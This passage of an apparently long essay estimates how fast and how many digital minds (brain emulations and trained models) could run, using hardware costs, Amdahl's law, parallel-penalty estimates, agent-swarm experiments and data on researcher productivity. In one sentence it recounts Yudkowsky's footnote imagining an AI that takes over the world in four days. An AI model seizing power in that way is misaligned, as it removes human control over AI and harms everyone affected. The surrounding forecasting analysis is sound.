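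But modest speed-ups may be nearly free. AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth* notes that an emulation running twice as fast as another needs about twice the computing power but about the same memory. The price of the 20,000-chip fleet depends on the memory needed, and the chips' arithmetic circuits are mostly idle when the emulation runs in real time. At five times real time, the fleet would still rent for $40,000 an hour, so the price of an hour of thought would fall to $8,000, which is still forty times that of a professional at $200 an hour.

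Hanson is far more optimistic about the cost of speed. On his blog, Overcoming Bias, he expects the price of an emulation's hardware to rise roughly in proportion to its speed, up to perhaps a million times human speed. Beyond that, each further gain would cost more than the last, up to a limit of perhaps a billion times human speed. He expects this because the brain works in parallel and its cells change far more slowly than circuits. Engineers could therefore keep dividing the neurons among more processors, and each processor would finish its share sooner. This seems right as long as calculation takes most of the time. Once messages between processors take most of it, further division gains very little. On present hardware that happens well below a hundred times real time, so Hanson's figure could hold only for a very different kind of hardware.

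### Why chips gained cores

Until about 2004, chip makers could raise the clock rate with almost every generation, because smaller transistors worked at a lower voltage and gave off less heat. Then the voltage stopped falling fast enough. The power a chip uses is roughly proportional to its clock rate times the square of its voltage, and a faster clock generally needs a higher voltage. Doubling the clock rate can therefore take up to eight times the power, while adding a second core at the old rate takes only twice, so makers added cores instead. Intel sold a Pentium 4 that ran at 3.8 GHz in 2004. An H100 runs at just under 2 GHz but does many thousands of operations in each cycle.

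Extra cores can speed up a mind, but only until exchanging results takes up most of each step. This partly settles an old forum debate over whether adding cores could help.

Purpose-built hardware might do away with the steps altogether. BrainScaleS, a series of machines from Heidelberg University, uses analogue circuits whose voltages follow much the same equations as a neuron's. The circuits physically reproduce each neuron's behaviour instead of calculating it, and they run about a thousand times faster than a cell. Some can also change their connections by simple learning rules. But a second-generation chip has only 512 neurons and about 130,000 synapses. A human brain's 170 trillion synapses would fill 1.3 billion such chips, and signals between the chips would again take longer than signals within them. So a thousandfold speed-up is possible for a very small network, but engineers lack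 a way to keep it as the network grows.

### Waiting for the experiment

How much a fast mind would speed up research depends on what else the research needs. Let p be the share of a project's time that goes on thought, and let the rest be waiting for experiments. If the thinking goes s times faster and the waiting stays the same, the whole project goes faster by a factor of

1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/s)

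Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law. If thinking takes 70% of a project's time and the researcher's mind runs a thousand times faster, p/s is 0.0007, waiting still takes 0.3 of the original time, and the project runs 3.3 times faster. Most of that gain comes from the first tenfold speed-up, which alone would make the project 2.7 times faster.

| Share of time spent thinking | 5 times faster thought | 10 times | 1,000 times |
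|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 70% | 2.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 90% | 3.6 | 5.3 | 9.9 |
| 99% | 4.8 | 9.2 | 91 |

The shares here are only illustrations, and they surely vary a great deal between fields. Yudkowsky puts theoretical mathematics at one end, because mathematicians need little besides time to think, and astronomy and high-energy physics at the other. He says doubling the speed of every astronomer's mind would mostly make them more frustrated about waiting for telescope time.

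He proposes a test for the fields in between. Most laboratories close at night so that their researchers can sleep. If a shortage of instruments limited their work, they would run the instruments all night, as observatories run telescopes. He concludes that most research is limited by thought. The test overstates this a little, because many instruments need a person to load samples and turn dials, and a fast mind in a computer would not help with that. AI laboratories, however, continue training runs through the night and do not leave their best chips idle, so by this test their researchers are short of compute for experiments as well as ideas.

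Yudkowsky still thinks that speed would matter a great deal, because discoveries build on one another, which he calls "serial causal depth". Nobody could have invented the jet plane at the same time as the internal combustion engine, however many inventors there were. Intel has not hired twice as many researchers to bring out new chips twice as fast, which suggests to him that its most valuable discoveries have to come after the current ones. (Carl Shulman, who commented on a draft, suggested that Intel might also be waiting for discoveries made elsewhere.) A mind running a thousand times as fast as a human could work through a thousand years of such steps in one year, which no number of people could do in that time.

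He compares the steps a computer can perform in sequence with the remarks in a conversation. If people had talked without a break for 150,000 years, making one remark every five seconds, they would have made about a trillion remarks. A processor from 2013 performs about a hundred times as many operations in sequence in a day. He grants that a multiplication is far simpler than a remark, so the comparison is of little use for estimating how fast a machine could think. But it does suggest that a well-designed program could use chains of reasoning too long for any brain to complete in the time it has.

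Yudkowsky finds it very plausible that the first AI designed by humans will be wasteful, using long sequences of steps where a better program would need short ones. Rewriting the program would then make the mind think faster on the same hardware, perhaps in one big jump. He considers this a likelier source of speed than faster chips, and he does not expect the serial speed of hardware to be a key factor in an intelligence explosion.

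The main reply to the waiting-time formula is that fast minds would not keep working the way slow ones do. People plan their experiments around their own pace, and an overnight experiment costs a sleeping researcher nothing. At a thousand times human speed, one night feels like more than a year. Such a researcher would have every reason to replace experiments with calculation, run many at once, stop the hopeless ones early and squeeze more out of each result. If that cut the waiting to a tenth, the formula would become

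1 ÷ (0.3/10 + 0.7/1,000) ≈ 33

instead of 3.3. Extra thought could pay for some of this. Suppose that ten times as much thinking per project halved the number of experiments it needed. A person would never accept that bargain, but the fast mind would finish 6.4 times sooner than an ordinary researcher, nearly double its earlier gain.

Economic incentives would push in the same direction. Yudkowsky argues that while brains cannot go faster, nobody gains much from faster robot hands, because the person directing them is still slow. Once thought is fast, the slow hands become the best thing to improve. But he adds that building new instruments takes longer than rewriting an algorithm, so waiting for them could still delay an otherwise very quick explosion. He pictures a fast civilisation shut in a box with slow internet access, using that access to get something better. In a footnote, he imagines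 an AI that takes over the world in four days and complains that it spent 20,000 years of its own time waiting for proteins in the post, which implies a speed-up of about 1.8 million times.

His example of a problem that a fast mind could solve without waiting for experiments was predicting the shapes of proteins. If a machine could do this by thought alone, he expected molecular nanotechnology, meaning machines built atom by atom, to follow very soon. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold has since become very good at predicting these shapes, and no such nanotechnology has followed. This is only a partial test, because he had in mind a superintelligence that would go on to use the predictions, and AlphaFold only makes them. But AlphaFold learned from well over 100,000 protein structures that laboratories had worked out over several decades, so it could avoid the wait because other people had already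 done the experiments. A fast mind could do the same wherever good data exist, but otherwise it would have to wait for experiments like anyone else.

### How fast trained systems work

Trained AI systems already read and write much faster than people. Marc Brysbaert's 2019 review of reading studies found that adults read English non-fiction at about 238 words a minute, so a book of 100,000 words takes seven hours. A leading language model can read the same book in about a minute, roughly 400 times as fast. Models commonly write about 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second. This is about 4,500 words a minute, perhaps a hundred times the speed of an ordinary typist. A model that reasons before it answers may write twenty words of reasoning for every word of its answer, which reduces its speed to about 200 words of finished text a minute, still faster than anyone composes.

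An AI that types much faster than a person may not finish research faster by the same factor. In *RE-Bench* (2024), METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, gave seven machine-learning research problems to AI agents and to more than 60 human experts. With two hours for each problem, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours in total they scored twice as high. METR found that the agents could write and test solutions more than ten times as fast as people, but gained less from extra time. Models have improved so much since then that the eight-hour crossing point must be out of date, but the comparison is still a useful warning. Research also depends on how long experiments take to run, and one that needs half an hour on a chip will take that long whether a person or an AI wrote the code.

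A model reads faster than it writes because it has the whole text at once and can process many words in parallel. It must write one token at a time, since each token depends on the ones before. For every token it writes, the chips fetch the numbers that make up the model from memory. An H100 fetches about 3 terabytes a second, so if a model uses 70 gigabytes of numbers for each token, a single chip can write at most about 43 tokens a second. Eight chips that share the model could reach about 340, but exchanging messages would slow them down, much as in an emulation.

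Special hardware has already raised this limit. Cerebras makes each processor from a whole silicon wafer and keeps the model in memory on that wafer. In 2024, the company reported running a model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) at about 2,100 tokens a second. That is about twenty times the usual speed, but a model of that size was already well behind the most capable ones.

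Most AI companies choose lower speeds, because serving each user faster means serving fewer users with the same chips. Once a chip has fetched a number from memory, it can use that number for many conversations at the same time. Hardware that writes one text as fast as possible could therefore write dozens at once, each only somewhat more slowly. Someone who wanted the most thinking from a fixed stock of chips would usually run many copies at a moderate speed, and would run a faster mind only where each step of the work depended on the previous one.

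## Running many copies

The number of copies that an owner can run is simple to state:

copies = available hardware ÷ hardware per copy

Both numbers on the right are changing quickly. AI 2027, a 2025 forecast, projected that the world's stock of AI chips would grow from about 18 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 to 40 million a year later and 100 million at the end of 2027.

If each emulation needs 20,000 H100s, the 2026 stock could run 2,000 emulations. But those chips belong to many owners and are already in use, so 1% of them is a more realistic allowance for one project. That share, 400,000 chips, would cost about $7 billion a year to rent and would run only 20 emulations. Working day and night, the 20 would do as much as 84 people on forty-hour weeks. At five times human speed, they would do as much as 420 people, which would enlarge the imaginary field of 10,000 researchers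 by about 4%.

Trained models need far fewer chips. At 8 to 16 H100s for each instance, the same 1% would run 25,000 to 50,000 of them.

| Kind of mind | Chips per copy | Copies on all 40 million chips | Copies on 1% of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emulation, high estimate | 40,000 | 1,000 | 10 |
| Emulation, middle estimate | 20,000 | 2,000 | 20 |
| Larger future model | 100 | 400,000 | 4,000 |
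| Present model, high estimate | 16 | 2.5 million | 25,000 |
| Present model, low estimate | 8 | 5 million | 50,000 |

The counts for trained models are probably too low, because many copies can share one set of chips and one stored set of parameters. If eight chips served 40 conversations at once, 1% of the stock would run two million copies. Emulations could not share memory this way because their synapses change as they learn. Two copies of one person would soon differ, and each would need its own 3.5 petabytes. A trained system that learned on the job by changing its own parameters would also lose some of the benefit of sharing, unless it could keep the changes small and store them separately.

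### What held up the first one

The copies could all appear in the first week or over several decades. Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg argued in *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (2010) that this depends on which obstacle delayed the first brain-level AI. The paper starts from a prediction by several AI researchers that cheap computers would have more processing power than a human brain within a few decades. These researchers expected somebody to write the software within about twenty years after that, so human-level AI would probably exist before 2060.

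Critics usually attack the second step, since having a fast computer does not mean knowing how to program a mind. In *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), a blog summary of the argument, Sandberg concedes much to the critics. Faster hardware had helped with chess, text processing and computer vision, but better software had often brought larger improvements. Since 1970 hardware capacity had grown a billionfold and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, but machine intelligence had not improved as radically. He suspected that progress in AI depended on rare insights that had to come one after another. If so, 10,000 people working for one year would probably not achieve more than 1,000 people working for ten.

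Suppose first that hardware is the last obstacle to brain-level AI. Researchers already know how to write the program, so they run it as soon as they can afford a big enough machine, and the first copy uses all of the machine's capacity. If the project's capacity then doubles every two years, it can run two copies after two years and 32 after ten.

If software is the last obstacle, hardware passes the necessary level and keeps improving while researchers look for the missing ideas, creating a hardware overhang. With the same two-year doubling, a ten-year wait for the software gives 32 copies on the first day, a twenty-year wait gives about 1,000, and a thirty-year wait gives about 33,000. The thirty-year wait would more than quadruple the field of 10,000 overnight.

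Sandberg concludes that optimists about software should expect an early intelligence explosion that at first grows only as fast as hardware does, while pessimists should expect a late and very sharp one. He finds it hard to argue coherently for a late but smooth explosion.

This argument oversimplifies both cases. In the hardware-limited case, the largest machine that one project can afford is only part of the world's hardware. If the first AI filled 1% of the world's chips and was obviously valuable, its owners could try to rent more. Programmers also tend to reduce the computing power that a first version needs, sometimes very quickly, and each halving doubles the number of copies that can run on the same chips.

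In the software-limited case, the argument depends on the software being a single missing piece. If the software improved through many partial successes, people would use the spare hardware to run each of them. The hardware would then already be running slightly less capable systems when the first brain-level one arrived, so a late explosion could be fairly smooth.

### Training leaves room for copies

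Trained AI fits neither case well, because training a model takes much more computing than running it. Even if a lack of hardware is the last obstacle to training the first brain-level AI, the hardware that trains it can be enough to run thousands of copies.

The chips used to train a model can run many copies of it afterwards. For each token of training text, a computer does about six operations per parameter. Two of these run the model, and the other four work out how to correct it. Writing a token with the finished model takes only the first two. Suppose a laboratory trains a model on 20 trillion tokens in 100 days. If its chips worked as efficiently afterwards, they could write 60 trillion tokens in the next 100 days, or about 7 million a second. At 100 tokens a second for each copy, that is 70,000 copies, whatever the model's size. Writing uses chips less efficiently than training does,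 so a tenth of that number may be more realistic, but 7,000 copies would still be a large research staff.

Developers also train models by having them attempt problems many times and rewarding the successful attempts. Much of this training consists of running copies of the model, so a developer that trains a model this way can already run a large number of them.

Shulman and Sandberg's early case therefore needs changing. They expected an early AI to leave little spare hardware because they were thinking about the cost of running it. But developers have spent heavily on training, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* reports that the computing power used in notable training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010. It now looks possible that AI will arrive early and with a lot of spare hardware, which is the combination most favourable to a sudden change.

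There are two reasons to expect a smaller jump. First, laboratories already use the chips to serve customers, test ideas and train the next model, so running many copies as researchers would displace some of that work. Second, laboratories have run copies of weaker models for years. If each new model is only slightly better at research than the last, replacing the old copies with new ones on the same hardware adds only that slight improvement.

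A system may also first reach a given standard only by using a great deal of computing power on each problem. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the mathematics of fluids. An agent here is a copy of a model that carries out a task using tools such as a code editor. Naam recounts in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that about 10,000 of them worked at once for 88 hours, which is about 100 years of work for one agent running without a break. If it took that many agents to do the work of one outstanding mathematician, even a very large data centre could run the equivalent of only a few such mathematicians.

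Noam Brown, the OpenAI researcher who speaks for this work, said he had no evidence that the problem needed 10,000 agents. In interviews described in Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”*, he said 1,000 might have done nearly as well. OpenAI had not run the comparison because it would have cost too much.

### When a copy costs less than a wage

In 2008, Shulman and Hanson argued about the economics of copying brain emulations. They agreed that a project would start selling emulated labour once an emulation cost much less than the wage of the worker it could replace. Hanson expected engineers to cut the cost fairly easily by several orders of magnitude, after which further savings would quickly become harder to find.

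In Shulman's *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff* (2008), the same threshold leads to a sudden change. Once an emulation costs less than a skilled worker's wage, the cheapest way for the project to add engineers is to copy one it already has. Each copy already knows the design, can study unfamiliar subjects at high speed, and can then be copied itself. The project is then limited by its supply of computers rather than experts. A few thousand people of mixed ability would have built the first affordable emulation, but Shulman argued that with a large share of a nation's servers, the project could immediately run "many millions of copies" and improve the software far faster.

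Reaching the break-even point would not by itself make it possible to run millions of copies. If a chip rents for $2 an hour and a worker earns $200 an hour, an emulation breaks even when it needs 100 H100s, which is 1/200 of the middle estimate. All 40 million chips could then run 400,000 copies. Five million copies would need hardware that rents for about $9 trillion a year. Shulman could answer that national computing capacity would be larger by then, or that the first copies would soon cut the cost further, but in that case the millions of copies would not come immediately.

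His conclusion requires far fewer copies than that, however. If each copy needs 100 chips, 1% of the stock would run 4,000 copies. Working day and night, they could do as much work as about 17,000 people, several times the staff of a project employing thousands. A sudden change remains possible after the correction, though it would be less dramatic than the one Shulman described.

Hanson expected competition to lower the price of emulated labour and spread the gains through the economy instead of leaving them in one laboratory. He also thought the leading project would need months or years to get regulatory approval, learn how to sell its emulations and wait for customers to reorganise around them. Shulman replied that, instead of selling its emulations, the project could have them write books, games and music to sell online, and use the profits to buy more hardware.

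The price of chips would probably not stay constant either. Suppose engineers cut the number of chips an emulation needs from 100 to 50. At the old wage, each chip could now bring in up to $4 an hour, so rival buyers would bid up the rent, and much of the gain would go to the chips' owners. A government could avoid this problem by assigning its own servers to the project, but a private company buying on the open market would pay more to expand.

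Trained models already pass Shulman's threshold. Sixteen H100s rent for $32 an hour, so a model that ran on them and could do a $200-an-hour researcher's whole job would be worth copying on its first day. Events so far partly support both Shulman and Hanson. Prices have fallen, as Hanson expected. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* reports that the model behind GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens in late 2022, and that less than three years later a faster model with better scores cost about $0.04. But OpenAI used an unreleased model for the Navier–Stokes work, which shows that a developer can use its best system before competitors or customers have access to it.

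### The parallel penalty

So far the arithmetic has counted a thousand copies as a thousand researchers. Economists allow for duplicated work and waiting by writing the effect of N researchers as

effect = N^λ

where λ, the parallel penalty, is below 1. With λ = 0.5 the effect is the square root of the number, so a hundred times the researchers give ten times the effect.

| Researchers multiplied by | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.7 | No penalty |
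|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2 | 5 | 10 |
| 100 | 10 | 25 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 630 | 10,000 |

If 50,000 copies joined the field of 10,000, the field would be six times as large and would progress 2.4 times as fast with λ = 0.5, or 3.5 times as fast with λ = 0.7. With a million copies, it would progress 10 or 25 times as fast, respectively. It would then do 10 to 25 years' work in one year, which might well be enough for a sudden change. With 50,000 copies, the change would still be gradual, though much faster.

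Running copies faster avoids the penalty because it adds no researchers to get in each other's way. With λ = 0.5, doubling every copy's speed increases progress as much as quadrupling the number of copies. A laboratory with fixed hardware would then do better to run its copies faster than to run more of them, up to the point where extra speed requires disproportionately more hardware.

The penalty also means that the competition Hanson describes would slow the leader. If three secretive projects each had a third of the copies, and λ were 0.5, each would progress at 58% of the pace of a single project with all the copies.

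Phil Trammell, an economist at the research group Epoch AI, thinks the standard formula overstates how much adding researchers can speed up research. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) notes that under any fixed λ above zero, research can go arbitrarily fast with enough researchers. He asks the reader to imagine a factory where robots build robots. No number of today's engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them, usually over several rounds. He argues that there is a limit to how many researchers can usefully work in parallel at any given time.

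Better tools raise that limit. An accurate simulator of the factory, for example, would let engineers test many changes at once. Trammell calls such tools "parallelization technology" and distinguishes three outcomes. If the tools improve at least as fast as the number of researchers grows, the usual forecasts hold. If they improve more slowly but still faster than technology in general, an explosion still happens, but later. If they only sustain ordinary exponential growth, automating research may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely. Nobody has measured which outcome applies to AI research.

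Digital researchers have some advantages over people because they can start with the same knowledge and share code and experiment logs without years of training. Trammell therefore expects a large one-off rise in the limit when machines take over the research. But copies of one model also share its blind spots. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. Developers could vary the copies by training them differently, and he expects that AI teams could eventually be more varied than human ones.

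NTT Research's *Can Adding More AI Agents Reduce Performance?* offers some small-scale support for this. In its experiments with groups of eight agents, teams that mixed two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, performed best. GPT-4o held more firmly to its own observations, while GPT-5.4 considered more alternative explanations. Replacing some copies of GPT-5.4 with GPT-4o helped even though GPT-4o is a much older and weaker model.

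### What groups of agents achieve

Until recently, researchers who wanted agents to cooperate mostly wrote elaborate instructions assigning each agent a role. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) predicted this would not last. Brown has since said OpenAI now trains some models alongside other agents, with tools for sending messages. Messages distracted models that had learned to reason alone, and he called the training very difficult.

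The best measurements of how much extra agents help come from tasks with a clear score. In *Agentic Swarms Discover Enhanchment of Fractional Chern Insulator Gaps* (2026), physicists used groups of agents to look for ways to strengthen an exotic state of matter. On one version of the problem, 5 agents took 2.8 hours to submit their first well-supported result with a score of at least 2, while 18 agents took 1.2 hours and 48 took 0.7 hours. About ten times as many agents reached such a result four times as fast, which implies a λ of about 0.6.

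The advantage shrank on harder targets. The groups of 18 and 48 agents both needed 2.5 hours to reach a score of 5, and the 48 took slightly longer to reach 10. The best scores were 7.06 for 5 agents, 10.56 for 18 and 10.76 for 48. On another version of the problem, 5 agents narrowly beat 18, though the larger group reached a score of 10 in less than half the time. Another group of 18 scored only 4.39 on the first version. Because there were so few runs and their results varied so much, the 0.6 figure is only a rough guide, but the groups did beat agents working alone with the same brief, quota and tools.

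Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, put λ between 0.5 and 0.7 for groups of agents using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Understanding AI, he found that this closely matched economists' estimates for human teams. If he is right, digital researchers have not yet gained much from being copies of the same model.

Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5.5 also showed that going from 1 agent to 10 improved results much more than going from 10 to 100. The group of 100 was far ahead after two hours, but groups of 10 and 30 caught up when they had more time.

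Other work is less encouraging about speed. *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026) gave agents a working program and its documentation, but not its code, and asked them to write a program that behaved the same way. Teams of strong agents scored higher than a single agent, but they cost 3 to 7 times as much and in most arrangements took longer to finish, because the work had to be divided and the pieces fitted together.

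A large group can also look cooperative when it is only making more attempts. If each agent has a 10% chance of solving a problem, ten working separately have about a 65% chance that at least one succeeds. *s³* (2026) accounts for this by comparing teams with the best of several solo attempts on the same budget. The teams were trained with rewards for their joint result, without assigned roles or a coordinator, and they did better than the solo attempts. Understanding AI describes similar findings from Microsoft Research and UC Berkeley, where teams beat individuals that had plenty of time and resources, and completed one task that no individual finished.

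Naam does not think such results are enough for an intelligence explosion. He argues that extra agents mainly help people get answers sooner and do much less to make harder problems solvable. If output grows as the square root of the number of agents, doubling output takes four times as many agents. With an exponent of 0.2 it takes 32 times as many, and with 0.1 it takes 1,024 times as many. Logarithmic growth is worse still, because going from 100,000 agents to a million adds no more output than going from one to ten. Naam reads the clearest evidence from larger teams as showing logarithmic growth or worse.

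He contrasts this with the assumptions in well-known models of an intelligence explosion. Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth give an illustration in which twice as many researchers write twice as many papers, so λ is 1. Alan Chan and colleagues assume that doubling research labour makes software improve about 2.6 times as fast, equivalent to a λ of about 1.4. A λ that high would mean extra researchers help one another more than they get in the way, and none of the agent experiments described here comes close to showing that.

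Naam also points to OpenAI's research staff, whose AI use per person, measured in tokens, grew 124-fold while the number of experiments each ran grew by only 60%. This gap is a poor measure of λ, even though it looks like strong evidence against a sudden explosion. Experiments need their own chips, and a laboratory short of them cannot run 124 times as many experiments, however well its agents cooperate.

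His distinction between speed and intelligence matters less here than he suggests. A sudden change differs from a gradual one in how long it takes, so a group that only gets the same answers sooner can still shorten the transition. Understanding AI makes the related point that agents that speed up AI experiments may produce a cleverer model without becoming cleverer themselves. Many test scores also have a maximum, so a score that flattens near the top is weak evidence of how fast an open-ended field would advance.

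Naam's objection is strongest where progress depends on an idea that no number of ordinary agents would find. Brown's account of the Navier–Stokes result supports this. He attributed less than 10% of the result to the use of many agents, because OpenAI had trained "a very powerful model". He did not rule out groups of agents making AI research three times as fast, but he did not expect anything close to a hundredfold gain soon. Noah Smith, the economist who published Naam's essay on his blog, was unsure how much the limits of groups matter while the models keep improving steadily.

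### How fast AI labour grows

Even a severe penalty might not matter much if the number of copies grew fast enough. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse estimate that growth in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. They take the fall in price since GPT-3.5 as a sign that running a model of fixed ability gets about ten times cheaper each year. The hardware available for running models grows about 2.5-fold a year. Together these give

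10 × 2.5 = 25 times as many copies a year

if developers use all the gains to run more copies of equal ability. Human research effort grows by at most 4% a year.

MacAskill and Moorhouse describe this as growth 600 times faster, because 25-fold growth is an increase of 2,400%. AI labour grows about 80 times as fast if we count doublings, which is a fairer comparison for anything that compounds.

The tenfold fall in cost is the weaker of the two factors. It comes from comparing two models' scores on a broad multiple-choice exam, and a small model can match a larger one on an exam without matching it at research. The hardware factor also cannot continue forever. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the growth of computing power to run into limits on electricity and chip production, perhaps within a decade. They estimate that, with these limits and without AI speeding up AI research, AI's research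 effort would grow a little over tenfold a year on average over the decade. But they may be too cautious in assuming that developers only make more copies, since running better minds on the same resources would often be worth more.

Suppose AI systems supply as much research effort as all human researchers, and their number then grows 25-fold in a year. Total research effort would rise from 2 times the human researchers' effort to 26 times. With λ = 0.5, research would speed up from 1.4 times the human-only pace to about 5 times, and another year of the same growth would bring it to 25 times. This growth comes only from AI systems becoming cheaper to run and from more chips, at rates that people were already achieving, so a speedup like this could begin without an intelligence explosion.

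Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, says that automating AI research could soon lead to billions of AI agents. The world's chips could run 2.5 to 5 million instances at the end of 2026. If that number grew at the same rate of 25-fold a year, it would pass 60 million by the end of 2027 and 1.5 billion by the end of 2028. If each set of chips served dozens of conversations at once, the total could pass a billion a year earlier. These figures are upper limits because they assume that every AI chip in the world is used to run copies, leaving none for training or experiments.

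## Copying an ordinary brain or an exceptional one

Emulating a brilliant mind would take no more chips than emulating a dull one. So far, each copy has been counted as one average researcher, but a copy would be only as capable as the brain it reproduces. Its makers could assemble a generic brain from wiring typical of people in general, scan an ordinary adult, or scan a leading researcher.

### Why the first emulation may be nobody in particular

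Schons expects the first emulations to be generic because nobody can collect enough data from one person. Modellers need recordings from a living brain to set each neuron's properties, but the best optical methods record about a million neurons at once, and a human brain has 86 billion. They would have to pool data from many brains and use it to infer how the neurons in a dead brain had behaved. The University of Warwick's *How close are we to a digital twin human brain* describes the same limit on how much of an individual's living brain anyone can observe. The obstacle seems to be practical, since Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional tests to guide complex "fidelity" tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, see no fundamental reason why a computer could not simulate one person's brain so closely that the simulation behaved just like the original.

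Scanning a particular person would also be expensive. Extrapolating from mice at current equipment prices, Schons estimates that the first human wiring diagram would cost about $100 billion and each later one tens of billions, so a project that chose a disappointing donor could not easily try another.

An emulation of a generic brain would know almost nothing. People's knowledge depends on which of their synapses are strong, and two people who have both learned calculus store it in different connections, so a blend of their brains would contain neither person's calculus. The emulation would have the right regions and kinds of neurons, but it would need years of learning before it could do research. Its talent would probably be typical, since its makers would be aiming for typical wiring.

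An emulation of a scanned adult would already be educated, but its skills would be those of the person scanned. An emulated accountant could do accounts, for example, but most adults have much less talent for research than the average researcher. A commenter on *The first AI probably won't be very smart* argued that most people cannot make technological breakthroughs, and that those who can have to work hard at it.

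### How unequal researchers are

In 1926 Alfred Lotka counted the papers of 6,891 authors in an index of chemistry and found that the number of authors with n papers was roughly proportional to 1/n². For every 100 authors with one paper, about 25 had two, 11 had three and one had ten. *A Review of Theory and Practice in Scientometrics* (2015) gives a rule that the historian Derek de Solla Price later drew from this pattern: half of all papers come from a group no larger than the square root of the number of authors. In the imaginary field of 10,000 researchers, 100 people would write half the papers.

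Lotka's evidence was rough. He credited only the senior author of each joint paper, and *Lotka's Inverse Square Law of Scientific Productivity* (2016) notes that statisticians have since found his curve-fitting method unreliable.

The physicist William Shockley (1957), in *On the Statistics of Individual Variations of Productivity in Research Laboratories*, found similar inequality among people employed to do much the same work. He reported that some researchers published at least fifty times as fast as others. Zener (1968), in *An Analysis of Scientific Productivity*, described a typical laboratory from Shockley's data in which more than a third of the staff published nothing in four years.

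Shockley found that output was roughly lognormal, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve. His explanation, as *Productivity of a Scientist* presents it, was that a researcher must clear eight hurdles to publish a paper:

1. find a good problem
2. make progress with it
3. recognise a worthwhile result
4. decide when to stop and write up
5. write adequately
6. learn from criticism
7. be determined enough to submit the paper
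8. make the changes that the journal asks for

A researcher who fails at any one of the eight tasks produces no paper, so the chances of succeeding at each multiply. Someone twice as likely as a colleague to succeed at three of them, and equally likely at the rest, will publish eight times as much. Multiplying many independent chances also produces a lognormal distribution.

Later data show at least as much inequality. The same chapter describes a lognormal fit to more than three million authors who published between 1969 and 2004, and a study of 15 million scientists between 1996 and 2011. Fewer than 1% of the 15 million published every year, but they produced 41.7% of all papers and 87.1% of those with more than 1,000 citations. In many regular jobs, the top 1% account for only 3% to 4% of output, according to 80,000 Hours' *How much do people differ in productivity?* (2021).

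These counts exaggerate differences in ability, because the head of a large laboratory may be named on papers that other people mostly wrote. In some fields, technicians are named on more than a hundred papers. But the counts have some value as evidence. In 1954 Wayne Dennis studied 71 members of the US National Academy of Sciences, along with eminent European scientists, and found that nearly all the highly productive ones had also become eminent.

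### What the choice of brain could be worth

Suppose that research output is lognormal and that σ, the standard deviation of its logarithm, is 1. A researcher who is one in a thousand is 3.09 standard deviations above the middle, so

output compared with the median researcher = e^3.09 ≈ 22

A few very productive people pull the average in such a distribution above the median by a factor of e^0.5, or about 1.65. Productivity 22 times the median is therefore about 13 times the average.

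The result depends heavily on σ. With σ = 0.5 the same person produces only 4 times the average, and with σ = 1.5 about 33 times. A σ of 1 fits Shockley's fiftyfold range fairly well, since someone two standard deviations above the median would produce 55 times as much as someone two below it. But it seems low compared with the newer data, because it gives the top 1% only 9% of the output.

With a factor of 13, the 20 emulations that 1% of the world's chips could run would do the work of about 1,100 average researchers instead of 84. An hour of an emulation's thought at five times human speed costs $8,000, but if that hour were worth 13 hours of an average researcher's time, the cost would fall to about $600 per average hour, only three times what the $200-an-hour professional earns.

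Like speed, talent is not subject to the parallel penalty. If λ is 0.5, making every copy 13 times as productive would help as much as running 169 times as many copies. This assumes that an exceptional researcher does the same kind of work as an average one, only more of it, so it may underestimate someone who can solve problems that no number of average researchers could.

### How much of the gap a scan would capture

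A scan copies what is in someone's head, but not their laboratory, students, reputation or luck. As 80,000 Hours points out, lottery winnings are very unequal even though every ticket had the same chance, and a copy of a winner would be no more likely to win than anyone else. Credit also tends to go to people who already have it, since researchers cite the papers that everyone else cites.

Schwartz, who compared library science with other fields, concluded that intellectual traits, education, institutional support and available time did not help explain differences in scholarly output. This might mean that scanning a prolific scholar would capture very little of what made them prolific. But members of one profession have passed many of the same examinations and interviews, and a trait that they all need and have to a similar degree will not explain much of the difference between them.

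The best evidence that differences between people explain some of the gap is that early performance predicts later output. 80,000 Hours reports that high-school students' scores in the International Mathematical Olympiad predict their later publications. Laboratories and reputation can't explain this, because teenagers have neither, though good schooling might. Another study in its review found that early-career performance predicted lifetime publications even after allowing for luck.

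People with exceptional output have probably been both talented and lucky, so their talent is likely to be less extreme than their output. Suppose the logarithm of output is the sum of two independent, normally distributed parts, one that a scan would copy and one that it wouldn't. If h is the first part's share of the variance, a researcher with one-in-a-thousand output typically has 22^h times the median talent.

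| Share of the variation copied (h) | Talent compared with the median | Talent compared with the average |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 22 | 13 |
| 75% | 10 | 7 |
| 50% | 4.7 | 3.7 |
| 25% | 2.2 | 1.9 |

If half the variation is in the brain, the 20 emulations do the work of about 310 average researchers. That is still a large gain for no extra hardware, but well short of tenfold. Nobody has measured this share, h, for this purpose. Some of what a scan does not capture would be easy to replace, since an emulated laboratory head could be given a staff of copies.

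Copying an exceptional brain could lose some of its talent. If an emulation were 10% worse than its donor at each of Shockley's eight hurdles, its output would be 0.9^8, or about 43%, of the donor's. An emulation of a leading researcher worth 13 average ones would then be worth fewer than six. Small errors in the emulation's learning rules could easily cause a loss this large, and testers might not notice them in ordinary conversation.

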